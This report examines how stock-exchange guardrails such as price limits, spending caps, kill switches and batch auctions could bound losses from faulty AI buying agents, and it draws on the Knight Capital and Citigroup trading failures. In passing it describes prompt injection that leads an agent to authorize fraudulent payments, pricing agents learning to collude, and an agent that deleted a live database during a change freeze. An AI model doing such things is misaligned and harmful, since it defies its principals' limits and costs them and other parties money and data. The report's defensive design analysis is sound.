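# Exchange-style guardrails for AI agents in advertising, procurement, energy and freelance markets

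## How exchanges restrain traders, and how AI agents go wrong

Exchange-style guardrails are rules that limit what an automated trader can do, whatever its software decides. Stock exchanges have added them over several decades of computer trading: caps on the price and size of an order, price bands outside which no trade can take place, halts that stop all trading for a few minutes and, on some venues, auctions that collect orders and clear them all at once. Software firms now offer AI agents that buy and bid in other markets, including advertising and corporate purchasing, and researchers have proposed applying some of the exchanges' rules to such markets. Whether the rules would limit the harm from a faulty agent depends on what each rule does and how agents fail.

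An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as buying, selling or bidding, without approval of each step. The principal is the person or firm that the agent acts for and that bears its losses. A guardrail is a rule that operates outside the agent and blocks, limits, delays or stops its actions. For example, a payment card that declines spending above $500 is a guardrail, but an instruction in the agent's prompt to spend no more than $500 is not, because the agent may misread or ignore it.

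### One order on its way through an exchange

Suppose a fund's trading software is buying 500 shares in a company that last traded at $20.00. It can place a market order, which trades at once at whatever price is available, or a limit order, which sets a quantity and the worst acceptable price, often with an expiry time. A limit order might be to buy 500 shares at $20.10 or less until four o'clock. The exchange will enforce that limit to the cent, but the software chooses it. If the software misreads the price and sets the wrong limit, the exchange will enforce the wrong limit just as strictly.

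The order next goes to the fund's broker, whose computers run a pre-trade check. This automatically tests an order's price, size or cumulative exposure (what all the client's orders together could cost) before the order reaches the market. Suppose the broker caps a single order at 2,000 shares and the day's total at $200,000. If the software adds a stray zero and orders 5,000 shares, the check rejects the order. If the software instead sends the correct order repeatedly, every copy passes the size test, because each is for 500 shares worth at most $10,050. The first nineteen copies go through, but the cumulative test blocks the twentieth because it would bring the total to $201,000.

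An order that passes goes to the exchange's matching system, which compares it with the order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at the venue. Suppose the sellers' side of the book looks like this:

| Shares for sale | Price asked |
|---|---|
| 200 | $20.02 |
| 200 | $20.05 |
| 300 | $20.40 |
| 100 | $26.00 |

Most stock exchanges use continuous trading for most of the day, which means the system matches each order when it arrives and, at any given price, fills earlier orders first. The limit order therefore takes the 200 shares at $20.02 and the 200 at $20.05, then stops because the next seller wants $20.40. The last 100 shares wait in the book as an offer to buy at $20.10. A market order would have bought them at $20.40. A market order for 5,000 shares, if no pre-trade check caught it, would use up every sell order in the table and pay $26.00 for the last 100 shares, 30% above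 the previous trade. The buyer would lose money, and everyone else's software would read $26.00 as the last price and might act on it.

Price bands are designed to prevent this. The exchange sets a reference price, which it uses to judge whether an order or trade is normal, and rejects anything outside a range around it. With a reference price of $20.00 and a band of 5% either way, nothing can trade above $21.00, so the $26.00 trade would be blocked. US stock markets use a moving version, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which adjusts each stock's band through the day and pauses trading in the stock when its price stays at the edge of its band.

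If the fund's software keeps sending orders that nobody intended, the broker or the exchange can use a kill switch, which stops that participant from trading and cancels its open orders. A circuit breaker pauses trading for all participants when the market reaches a set trigger, often a fall of a given size. This gives people time to find out what happened without first having to work out who caused it. Bands and halts may both create a magnet effect, in which traders who see a price nearing the limit rush to get their orders in and so push the price there sooner.

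In a batch auction, the venue collects orders over an interval, which may last a fraction of a second or an hour, and clears them together at one price. If the fund's limit order had gone into such an auction with the same sellers, 400 shares would still have traded, but all at one price between $20.05 and $20.10, depending on the venue's tie-breaking rule. The fund would have gained nothing by arriving a millisecond before another buyer. If the venue allows cancellations, the interval also gives traders some time to withdraw a bad order before it trades.

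### What AI agents buy in late 2026

Consumer agents are the most visible. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through any accounts the user gives them access to. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 the company extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. For US subscribers on the $100 plan, Dots can also pay through ChatGPT Wallet (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). For every purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a stand-in card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

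A Wallet purchase therefore does not strictly meet the definition of an AI agent given above, because a person approves the step that matters. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A spending limit with an end date is close to a pre-trade check plus an expiry time. Some sellers prefer to keep agents out altogether. Constantin notes that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform and that United Airlines said in November it would block them from booking tickets.

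Advertising agents do much of the work but have less authority over the money. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes software that starts from a campaign brief, looks up available advertising space, checks audiences and negotiates a price, yet "still stops before money moves". In television, executives from three technology firms told IBC's *Call my agent* (2026) that the industry was still in the early stages of working out where agents fit. Mastercard has announced a broader role for agents. In the example Fortune (2026) gave in June, a coffee shop planning a launch authorizes an agent to buy services from web and advertising providers.

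The sums are larger in procurement, where firms and public bodies buy from suppliers. Vertice (2026), which sells an agent that negotiates software purchases, reported a tally in September of $500 million over more than 4,000 negotiations, an average of a little under $125,000 each. The figure is the company's own count and doesn't show who signed the contracts. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes companies still deciding how much authority to give such software.

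### Seven faults

The simplest error is a wrong price, where the agent offers or accepts a price far from what the good or service is worth or what the principal would agree to. For example, it might bid $40 instead of $4 for a click on an advertisement, or quote a freelancer's hourly rate as the fee for a whole job. The agent can also get the quantity wrong, such as by ordering twelve pallets of printer paper instead of twelve boxes.

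An agent stuck in endless repetition makes the same reasonable purchase or bid again and again, perhaps because it received no confirmation and concluded that the first attempt had failed. Each order looks fine on its own, so only the running total shows the fault. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that when an extra action costs almost nothing, agents may produce "agentic spam", such as brute-force haggling and rapid-fire automated queries.

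Traders rarely buy the wrong thing on a stock exchange, because a company's ordinary shares are interchangeable and a short code identifies them. A software license, a translation job or an advertising slot aimed at a particular audience comes with a description, and an agent can misjudge whether that description matches what its principal needs. It might buy 200 licenses, the right number at the right price, for a product the principal's staff cannot use, and a rule about prices cannot catch that mistake.

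An agent may also act on false information in a way that would be sensible if the information were true. Sometimes the model itself invents the information. *Virtual Agent Economies*, a companion paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), lists hallucination, a model's confident invention of facts, among the known flaws that guardrails must allow for. Sometimes the information is late. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists conversion lag, the delay between a click on an advertisement and the sale that follows, alongside "confident mistakes" among the obstacles to trusting an agent with advertising money. An agent that overlooks this delay may stop an advertisement that is working.

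Somebody may also have planted the falsehood. Tomašev and colleagues describe how this works in *Distributional AGI Safety*. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or database entry. The agent retrieves it during an ordinary search, trusts its content and follows the instructions, which can include authorizing a fraudulent transaction. The payment might well fall within every price and size limit that the principal has set.

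Correlated error occurs when many agents make the same mistake at about the same time because they share a model, data or instructions. One shop's agent that misreads a price list and orders too much is a nuisance, but ten thousand agents that misread the same list can exhaust a supplier's stock, even if every order passes its pre-trade check. Tomašev and colleagues write that it can be a strength for a group's agents to be copies of one base model, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but copies are also more likely to make the same errors at the same time.

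Learned collusion is harder to call a fault, because the agents' principals gain from it. Agents that set prices learn by trial and error that they earn more when none of them undercuts the others. Prices then settle above the competitive level without any message or agreement, and customers pay more. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to do this just by observing market signals. Prices can rise without a sudden jump, so they may not trigger a circuit breaker, and a price band centered on recent prices will come to allow the inflated ones.

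### Putting the restraint in the market

Most safety research has tried to make the individual AI system reliable. The proposal under examination shifts part of that burden to the marketplace.

Alignment usually means that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that it is also a property of the rules under which agents interact. They compare a market to chess, where the rules determine which moves are possible before any player has a strategy. If the rules reward a harmful habit, an agent that learns may well acquire it, and better training of that agent may not be enough to prevent this.

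The main example Inverso and colleagues give is speed. Under continuous trading, time priority favors whoever arrives first, so fast firms compete to trade against orders whose prices are a tiny fraction of a second out of date. They race because the rules make it profitable, not because they are malfunctioning. A batch auction treats all orders within an interval as simultaneous, so traders compete on price instead of speed. Inverso and colleagues concede that this arguably gives up some continuity in price discovery, the process by which trading establishes the going price.

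They also separate what a designer can build into a market from what depends on its users. After matching, no buy order should remain in the book at a price that meets a waiting sell order. That follows from the matching rules alone, so a designer with a formal model of the market can hope to prove it. Strategic delay and the manipulation of priority, however, depend on how agents respond to the rules. Inverso and colleagues think simulation helps there, but it samples only some runs of a market and cannot by itself characterize everything the rules permit.

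The argument applies mainly to behavior that agents learn because it is rewarded, such as racing or collusion. It applies much less to blunders such as a misplaced decimal point. Incentives don't cause these errors, so better incentives won't prevent them, though a ceiling might limit the damage.

The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* come closer to dealing with blunders. Tomašev and colleagues worry that general intelligence could emerge from many limited agents trading skills, so they would keep such agents in a controlled marketplace with four layers of protection: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The circuit breakers are part of the market design and come in tiers. When monitoring detects a breach of a risk threshold, the system can raise transaction costs for the fastest agents or the affected part of the market, or cap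 the rate at which they send requests. The highest tier pauses all non-essential agent activity. A halt automatically refers the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Stock exchange halts mostly respond to prices and last a set number of minutes. The proposed circuit breakers would also respond to activity, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources, and they would last until someone had diagnosed the problem. An open-ended pause is tolerable in an experiment but harder to accept when a firm needs a delivery by Friday or a grid needs power this afternoon. The section on circuit breakers sets no thresholds and does not define which activity is essential.

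In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues say they want such rules in place early. They point to the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden collapse of US share prices in which automated trading played a part, and expect AI agents to negotiate for people faster than anyone can supervise. They use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents deal with one another, and "permeability" for how much events inside and outside it affect each other. Advertising, procurement, energy and freelance markets are highly permeable, because agents there spend real money with counterparties who never joined an experiment. An exchange sees every order on its own venue, but in several of these markets no single operator sees all the activity or can stop it.

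Inverso and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues argue for the rules they recommend, but neither group reports testing them. Any evidence that the rules work therefore has to come from the exchanges' own record, power markets that already run on similar rules, and trials with simulated agents.

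## Deciding which harm to bound and whether the rules fit the market

Before choosing a rule, a designer has to decide whose loss to limit and to what amount. An agent that pays $100 for a $10 part costs its principal $90, but the seller gains the same $90, so the market as a whole is no poorer. If the agent buys parts that nobody needs, or holds out for a better price until a useful sale falls through, the market as a whole loses value. Outsiders can also be harmed, for example when a freak price misleads other traders. Principals can limit their own losses by restricting their own agents, but only a rule that covers many agents can limit the harm those agents do together.

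### A ceiling on the principal's loss

Suppose a unit is worth v to the principal. The guardrail allows a price of at most p, which is above v, and an order of at most q units, and n orders can go through before something stops the agent. The agent can then overpay by at most p − v on each unit and q × (p − v) on each order. In total:

overpayment ≤ n × q × (p − v)

For an agent that sells, p is the lowest price allowed and the last term becomes v − p. The hardest number to determine is n. Unless a rule limits it, n is the agent's speed multiplied by the time it takes someone to notice.

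The formula assumes that every unit really is worth v. If the agent buys the wrong product, or more than the principal can use, the units may be worth nothing and the loss is the whole sum spent. A price limit closer to v doesn't solve this, because any price is too high for something useless. Only a cap on cumulative spending bounds the loss. (Fixed limits on price, size and number of orders do add up to such a cap, n × q × p, but often a very loose one.)

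A spending cap of C also limits overpayment on goods that the principal can use. If each unit is worth v dollars to the principal and the agent pays at most p dollars per unit, each dollar buys goods worth at least v/p dollars, so the agent can overpay by at most C × (1 − v/p).

In a hypothetical example, an agent should buy 200 units at $10 each, for a total of $2,000. Its principal has limited it to $12 a unit, 250 units an order and $3,000 a day.

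One day the agent enters ten times the correct price. Without guardrails it could pay $20,000 for $2,000 worth of goods, but the price limit rejects the order. The next day it enters the correct price but a hundred times the quantity. The size limit rejects this order, which would have spent $198,000 on units the principal has no use for. On the third day it sends the correct order every second. Each copy passes the price and size limits, so if nobody noticed for ten minutes, the agent would place 600 orders and spend $1.2 million. The daily cap blocks the second copy, which would bring the total to $4,000.

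The agent could still buy 250 units at $12, which would use up the $3,000 and waste $1,000 of it. The principal would overpay by $400 on the 200 units it needs and spend $600 on 50 it doesn't need. If the units are the wrong product, the whole $3,000 is wasted. The cap also resets every day, so a fault that nobody notices for a week could cost $21,000.

A lower cap would reduce these figures, but it would also block more legitimate purchases. *APEX* (2026) tested spending rules on agents that pay for online services. The rules cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the rules blocked those that would have exceeded the budget. The saving counts as harm avoided only if the blocked requests were mistakes. A principal therefore has to weigh the most it could lose in a day against the harm of refusing a legitimate purchase.

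These figures hold only if something outside the agent enforces the limits. In the simulated purchases of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buying agents sometimes accepted deals above the user's budget, mainly when the budget was too low for the product. When the budget was high, they stayed within it but often overpaid. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which deals with what agents spend on calls to AI models, notes that the cost of a call is unknown until it finishes. A monitor that adds up costs afterwards can therefore stop the agent one call too late. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalog of 63 budget overruns by AI agents, describes a remedy, which is to reserve the highest likely cost before each call and refuse any call that would break the cap.

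### Random traders that could not make a loss

Capping each principal's loss might let a market full of faulty agents still get goods to the buyers who value them most, but it doesn't guarantee this. The best-known evidence for the effect is an experiment that the economists Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published in 1993.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, exchanged single units of an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. Buyers could announce bids and sellers could announce offers at any time. When a bid and an offer crossed, the trade took place at the earlier of the two prices and canceled all other bids and offers.

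Gode and Sunder ran this market with business students and with two kinds of computer program. The unconstrained programs picked whole-number prices at random from 1 to 200. The constrained programs also picked at random, but a buyer could not bid above its value and a seller could not offer below its cost. Neither kind learned or remembered anything. The students traded for four minutes and the programs for 30 seconds, under five patterns of supply and demand.

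Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the averages for the five markets. Average efficiency ranged from 48.8% to 90.0% for the unconstrained programs, from 97.1% to 99.9% for the constrained ones and from 90.2% to 100% for the students. In the market where the students did worst, the constrained programs beat them by almost seven percentage points. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder recalls spending months with Gode looking for a bug that would explain the result.

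The no-loss rule sets p equal to v, so no buyer can overpay. Sunder lists three ways a market can waste potential gains. Traders can make losing deals, they can fail to agree on profitable ones, or the good can go to a buyer who values it less than another buyer does. The no-loss rule prevents the losing deals. Repeated bidding gives traders more chances to agree. Sunder reports that in a simple model with random traders, the minimum expected efficiency is 50% if the auction ends after one round and 81% if it continues.

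The no-loss rule also helps buyers who value the good most, who tend to trade first without trying to because they draw their bids from a wider range. A buyer with a value of 150 has a 47% chance of bidding enough to meet an offer at 80, while a buyer with a value of 60 has no chance.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes simple limits can make up for poor judgment. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, concludes that market rules matter even more when the traders are software whose aims may be opaque. But the experiment also needed a no-loss rule. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real venue could impose this rule, because it doesn't know what a purchase is worth to each buyer. The limit has to come from the principal. If the principal doesn't know the value either, the protection disappears, and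 Sunder agrees that the freedom to refuse a bad offer doesn't help a buyer who cannot recognize one.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that prices settled down. In their own simulations of the constrained programs, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, against 1.70 among human traders. Prices that vary this much would make a poor reference for a price band. A market can also capture 99% of the possible gains while some principals get much less than they would at the competitive price. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that individual profits differed more from their theoretical levels among the constrained programs than among people.

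### When agents make the same mistake

The random traders made independent errors, an advantage that AI agents may lack. An absurdly low bid from one program did not affect that program's next bid or any other program's, so a better bid would probably follow.

*Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2008) simulated 200 random traders under the no-loss rule and showed that the result depends heavily on fresh attempts. Average efficiency was 91.0% when each trade cleared the order book and let the remaining traders draw new prices. It fell to 49.7% when every order stayed in the book and each trader could quote only once. An AI agent that has misread a product description can also try again, but it may well repeat its mistake, which makes it more like the traders with one chance.

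Errors shared between agents are a bigger problem. Suppose a hundred buying agents misread the same web page and decide that a $10 part is worth $100. If each agent sets its own limit, the no-loss rule allows all of them to pay $100, and there may be no sensible bids to hold the price down. If the principals set the limit at $12, no agent overpays by more than $2 a unit, however many share the mistake. This is a strong reason for principals, rather than agents, to set the limit. However, a price limit doesn't cap the agents' combined demand, which could still overwhelm a supplier.

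Some simple statistics show why numbers alone don't fix this. If N buyers each misjudge a value with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two buyers' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With 100 buyers and a σ of $1, the average is typically off by 10 cents if the errors are independent. If ρ is 0.77, it is typically off by 88 cents, and adding more buyers barely reduces the error.

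In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Based on earlier research, Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The questions were about world events, not prices, and the models (GPT-4o and others of its generation) are now old, but better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

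Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, since people are also drawn to the same tempting wrong answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on how the researcher defines independence and which models and questions the researcher includes. The size of the effect in a real market is therefore uncertain, but it would still be rash to assume that agents' errors are independent just because different companies built them.

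AI agents can also share a habit that a price limit cannot correct. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran an auction much like Gode and Sunder's with 22 traders, all using the same AI model. Average efficiency per round ranged from 36% to 67% for GPT-5.4, from 58% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 79% to 91% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The GPT-5.4 traders improved their offers a cent at a time and mostly refused to deal until the gap between the best bid and the best offer had almost closed, and many rounds ended before it did.

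Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades, and the setup differed too much from the 1993 one for a direct comparison. AI agents also don't always hold out like this. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents that bargained one to one over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain. But where agents do hold out, the waste comes from trades that never happen, so a rule that only blocks bad trades cannot recover it.

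### Faults and guardrails

The table lists the seven faults from the previous section against the main guardrails. It assumes that someone other than the agent sets the limits.

| Fault | Price limit or band | Order-size limit | Cumulative spending cap | Kill switch or circuit breaker | Batch auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | Caps overpayment per unit | Caps units per order | Caps the total | Stops later orders | May clear well below a single reckless bid |
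| Wrong quantity | Little help | Caps each order | Caps the total | Stops later orders | Allows time to cancel |
| Endless repetition | No help | No help | Caps the total | Stops later orders | Allows time to cancel |
| Wrong item | No help | Caps useless units per order | Caps the total | Helps only after someone notices | No help unless someone notices in time |
| False information | Helps if the price is abnormal | Helps if the size is abnormal | Caps the total | Helps only after someone notices | No help unless someone notices in time |
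| Correlated error | Caps each principal's overpayment; a band can hold back a price surge | Caps each order but not the combined demand | Caps each principal's loss but not the combined loss | A circuit breaker pauses everyone; a kill switch stops one participant | Allows time to cancel, but shared errors still move the price |
| Learned collusion | A buyer's own limit caps what it pays | No help | Caps the buyer's spending but not the price | A slow rise may never trigger it | Little help |

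The spending cap is the only guardrail that bounds the principal's loss from each of the first five faults. It is also the crudest, because it blocks good and bad purchases alike and takes effect only when the budget is nearly spent. The other limits can stop a bad order before it uses up the budget.

### Five tests of fit

Even a guardrail that suits the fault may not work in a given market. Stock exchanges have five features that make their rules workable, and a designer can check whether another market has each of them.

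The good should be standard, like a company's shares, so that a single price limit can cover every order. If two logo designs have the same price, one may be a bargain and the other a waste of money. The less standard the good, the harder it is to put a figure on v, and the more the principal has to rely on the spending cap.

Price bands, and halts that respond to prices, also need a reference price that faulty agents cannot easily move. Recent trades work well enough in a busy market with many independent buyers. If sales are rare or private, there may be no recent price to use, and if most buyers rely on one model, recent prices may already contain its error. A rule that borrows its price from another market is only as reliable as that market. Aldridge cites a European regulator's review of periodic share auctions, which found that 99.9% of orders tracked reference prices from other venues.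 A false price at one of those venues could pass into the auctions.

All orders should pass through one gate that enforces the rule. An agent that can buy through four platforms, each with its own $3,000 cap, can spend $12,000. If one route has no check, the agent's total spending has no limit. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts how, in July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone, but nothing between the agent and the database enforced it.

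Whoever runs the gate needs both the authority to stop trade and a reason to use it. A platform that takes a commission on every sale earns money from an agent's mistakes, at least until customers complain or leave. Authority without the right incentive can make matters worse. Aldridge describes how the firms that assemble each batch of transactions on public blockchains choose its contents and order, and how this control has turned trading ahead of other people's orders into an established business.

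Lastly, buyers and sellers must be able to tolerate delays. Halts and batch auctions both delay good orders along with bad ones. In Aldridge's model of a batch auction, even the most urgent traders wait half the interval on average, which would be thirty minutes in an hourly auction. That would hardly matter to an office restocking printer paper, but an advertiser bidding for space on a web page already loading would lose the slot long before the auction cleared.

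## Limiting each order before it is sent

A principal can restrict its own agent's orders by placing a check between the agent and the seller, without waiting for a marketplace to adopt new rules. Stock traders have used such checks for years, and regulators have published detailed findings on two cases in which the checks failed.

### Price, quantity and expiry

If the principal fixes a limit order's price, quantity and expiry time before the agent starts work, the agent can still choose the seller, when to buy and any price below the limit. But it cannot spend more than the limit price times the quantity, or spend anything after the order expires.

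A buy order without a price limit is dangerous when few people are selling. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a mistake at Citigroup's London firm in May 2018. A client was moving about 3.5 million shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million limit on order size. Staff got around this limit by splitting the purchase in two, and sent the first part, 2 million shares, with no price limit. They noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction had ended. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Citigroup then stopped its traders from sending orders without a price limit unless a senior desk head approved.

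An offer that stays open is also a risk. Suppose the buying agent from the previous section, which needs 200 units at about $10, offers a supplier $12 a unit and sets no expiry. If a month later the going price has fallen to $7, the supplier can accept the old offer and collect an extra $5 a unit. If the agent has already bought the units elsewhere, the principal pays for another 200 it doesn't need. An offer that lapses after an hour avoids both problems.

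The drawback is missed purchases. If every supplier asks $12.50, the agent buys nothing, even when the principal would rather pay the extra 50 cents than run out.

### Checks around the order

The previous section limited the agent to $12 a unit, 250 units an order and $3,000 a day. Brokers and exchanges use several other checks that would suit this agent.

A maximum order value blocks orders that are within the price and size limits but cost too much in total. The agent normally spends $2,000, so a maximum of $2,500 would block an order for 250 units at $12 each, which is within both limits but costs $3,000.

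The daily total should include open orders as well as completed purchases. If the agent offers each of three suppliers up to $12 a unit for 200 units, it has spent nothing yet, but all three could accept and send bills totaling $7,200. A check that reserves $2,400 for the first offer will block the second until the first expires or the agent cancels it.

Duplicate detection checks whether a new order matches a recent one. An agent that orders 200 units every morning for a week never reaches the daily cap, but it buys 1,200 units too many and wastes $12,000. A duplicate check that looks back seven days would block all six extra orders. The check should compare items rather than exact wording or quantities, because an AI agent might ask for 199 units the second time.

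A message limit caps how often the agent can request, change or cancel anything. It keeps the agent from flooding suppliers with queries, and it can slow an agent stuck in a loop before it has spent any money.

The kill switch is for faults that the other checks miss. It can cancel open orders but can't undo a purchase that a supplier has accepted, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it. It also has to work when the AI model fails. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 published designs for AI agents that trade shares. None described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs came with code, but none of that code enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that closes a position once losses reach a set level) outside the model. These are research designs whose released code can't place orders, so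 anyone who adapts them for real trading will have to add the checks. The paper also cites a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

### What the US and EU rules require

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that give customers direct access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

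Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker's systems must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of range, whether checked one by one or over a short period. The rule requires the thresholds to be "appropriate" but sets no figures. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

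These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them. A broker may delegate some checks on legal compliance to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not the financial checks, and it remains responsible for all of them. Brokers also have their own reason to enforce the limits, because they can lose money if a customer cannot pay.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to the broker might be a bank, a card issuer or the principal's finance department.

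The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK has kept its wording. It requires firms to block orders outside a set price range, cap the value and volume of each order, and limit the number of messages they send. Every order counts toward the limits as soon as the firm sends it.

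RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which the US rule does not mention. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every venue. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

Another provision requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This would protect the buying agent's principal against a week-long fault, which could cost $21,000 under the daily cap alone. If the agent also switched off after every two purchases, with a maximum order value of $2,500, it could waste at most $5,000, however long the fault went unnoticed.

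A firm may send an order that its checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. The trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. If clients have direct electronic access to a market through a firm, the European Commission requires the firm to set their limits based on its own assessment of each client.

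### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, had been subject to Rule 15c3-5 for about a year when its software went wrong. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to detect when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

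In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted.

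In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight lost only about $115 on the average trade, which was for about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would have had little effect. The losses grew large because Knight made almost 1,500 trades a second.

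Knight did have some relevant limits. One kept order prices within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The account where the unexplained trades piled up had a position limit of $2 million, but that limit wasn't connected to the system sending the orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades. It did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

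Knight also missed a warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages as they came in, and nobody acted on these.

Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading.

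The SEC found that simple precautions could have helped. A second technician might have spotted the missed server, and the router could have compared the orders it sent with those it received. Automatically blocking new orders past a firm-wide threshold would also have limited the loss, whatever the cause. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

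### Citigroup, May 2022

On May 2, 2022, Citigroup's London desk had the opposite problem, a single instruction that was thousands of times too large. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, reconstructed the events in its *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The software processed this as 58 million units of a share index, at about $7,684 each, and created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total in a field that would normally have shown the mistake. But a data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the unit price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale.

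The basket then went through several sets of checks (values are rounded):

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading algorithm refused orders with missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
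| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks, which a trader could not override, stopped any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. A pop-up window listed 711 messages, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. Most of these warnings concerned single-stock orders above $50 million or above 30% of a stock's average daily volume. Another should have shown the value of the whole basket, but it gave no figure because market data was missing. A final window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

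Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped the whole basket. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened that limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it for more than two years.

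Human monitoring added little protection. The team that usually watched these trades was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out nearly all of them. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had found the error and canceled the orders.

By then the basket had been trading for about 14 minutes. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and would lose $48 million, and an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. The checks had stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket by value, and the algorithm was selling the rest slowly because it was designed to spread the sale over the day. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader intended.

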